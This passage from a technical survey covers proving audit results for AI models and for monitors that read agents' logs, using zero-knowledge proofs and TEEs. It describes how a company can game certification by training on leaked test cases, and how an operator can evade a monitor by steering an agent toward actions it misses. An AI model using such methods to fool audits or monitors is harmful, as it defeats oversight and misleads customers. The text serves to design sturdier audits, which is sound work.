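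*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, in which the developer commits to the training data and the final weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. A user can then send any function of the data and the weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof. One audit tested whether a recommender system ranked an item lower than it should. Getting an answer to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while getting within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Checking whether any of 1,020 training images resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108. An audit that required training the recommender twice, to see how a change would affect it, cost $8,456.

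These models were far smaller than the language models that read an agent's log. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect against manipulation of the training data.

### Passing the audit with a bad model

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest company can get a certificate for a bad model even if every proof is valid.

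Their main example is an insurer that wants to deny as many claims as possible, while an auditor requires its model to be at least 95% accurate. If the insurer sees the auditor's test cases before training, it can add them to its training data with the right answers and surround each with slightly altered cases marked "deny". A decision tree trained on this data answers every test case correctly and denies practically everything else. The insurer can then truthfully prove that it trained the model properly and that the model passed the test.

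The same approach defeats certificates for fairness, and a related one defeats certificates for differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any one person in its training data:

| Certified property | Assumption that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The company commits to its model before it knows the test cases | Over 99% on the test cases, under 30% on new cases |
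| Fairness (equal approval rates for two groups) | The same | A gap near 0 on the test cases, near 100 percentage points on new cases |
| Differential privacy | Each person appears only once in the training data | Much weaker privacy than the certificate promises for people whose records the company copied |

The figures for accuracy and fairness come from decision trees trained on public datasets, most with 1,000 test cases. Preliminary experiments suggest that the attack also works on neural networks. It can succeed even if the company knows only a small part of the test set. Comparing the training data with the test data did not reliably expose the attack, because the company can add more copies of the test cases until the averages match.

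Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier certification schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used a public dataset, as their papers suggest. The other three withstood the attack. ZKAudit was not among the nine, but its proof of training would not have stopped the insurer, which did train on the data it committed to. However, ZKAudit lets the user choose the audit function after the developer has committed to the weights, so the user can avoid the problem by including new test cases in that function. Using a well-known benchmark would not avoid it. The same is true of the benchmark proofs by South and colleagues.

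The proposed remedy is to fix the order of the steps:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws new test cases at random and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves in zero knowledge how the committed model did on them.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how much such a test reveals about new cases. Suppose the auditor tests n cases and accepts the model if its measured error rate is at most t + δ. The probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes is then at most

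2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.07%. If t is 5%, the auditor accepts a measured error rate of up to 7% and can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9%. To halve δ, the auditor needs four times as many cases, and the company has to prove the model's answer to each of them.

### A test set for a monitor

This method does not transfer directly to a monitor, because 10,000 randomly drawn sessions would contain only about 10 harmful ones. The program that always returns "clear" would have an error rate of about 0.1% and pass easily. The auditor needs a separate set of harmful sessions, large enough to measure recall. A monitor that catches 90% of them could have a true recall anywhere in these ranges, at the usual 95% confidence level:

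| Harmful sessions tested | Caught | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor would have to search about a million real sessions to find 1,000 harmful ones. Staging harmful sessions is more practical, but the measured recall then applies only to the kinds of harm the auditor thought of. In Mnemom's tests of its own monitor, detection ranged from 71.9% to 100% depending on the kind of attack, so an operator who chose the mix of attacks could raise or lower the overall detection rate.

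Someone also has to decide which test sessions are harmful. These labels are an input to the proof, so if they are wrong, the certified error rate is wrong too. The auditor should therefore supply the labels, not the operator.

Even a large, well-labeled test set supports conclusions only about sessions that resemble it. If an operator looks for actions that the monitor misses and then has the agent take them, the resulting sessions are not a random sample, and the monitor's recall on them could be close to zero regardless of the certificate.

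### Keeping the test secret and the monitor unchanged

In the method Luck and colleagues propose, the company sees the test cases after it commits to its model. It can then tune the next version to those cases, so the auditor needs new ones for every audit. For a monitor, that could mean staging another 1,000 harmful sessions. Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead hide the cases with multi-party computation, or keep testing the model on users' real queries.

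A TEE can also keep the test secret. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the company sends its encrypted model to a TEE and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. Neither side sees what the other sent. Later, another TEE loads the model for customers, stops if the hash has changed, and attaches a statement with the model's hash and audit score to each reply.

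The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and produced fewer than two words per second, compared with 202 tokens per second on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but that figure applies to an ordinary processor without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

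The model fit into memory only after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. The rounded model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, while the full model, which runs on the GPU with more precise weights, answered 58.9%. The design lets a company deploy the full model based on an audit of the rounded one. For a monitor, this would weaken the certificate considerably, because the error rate would be that of a different model from the one that reads the records.

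Zero-knowledge proofs of test results are now being developed for language models too. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. This is the right order. The auditor also chooses the measure, such as how strongly the model favors the right answers on a set of safety questions. With texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the model's main operations, measured separately, so a complete proof would take longer. At 131 seconds per text, a test with 1,000 texts would already take about 36 hours, and an agent's log is often much longer than 512 tokens. The proof also applies to a rounded copy of the weights, so the fixed-point mismatch from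 the previous section arises here too.

After the test, the customer needs evidence that the operator still uses the monitor that passed. Proving every run would provide it, but with the overhead described in the previous section. South and colleagues suggest a method that needs fewer proofs, in which customers challenge the company to prove individual answers, at random or when an answer looks suspicious. Random challenges work better for a monitor, because a false "clear" rarely looks suspicious.

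The certificate should include the commitments to the weights and the instructions, the image ID of the verdict rule, and any threshold the rule reads as input, so that any change to the monitor is visible.

The agent can change as well. If the company gives it a new model or new tools, it may cause harm in ways the test sessions did not cover. The auditor then has to test the monitor again, even though its hashes have not changed.
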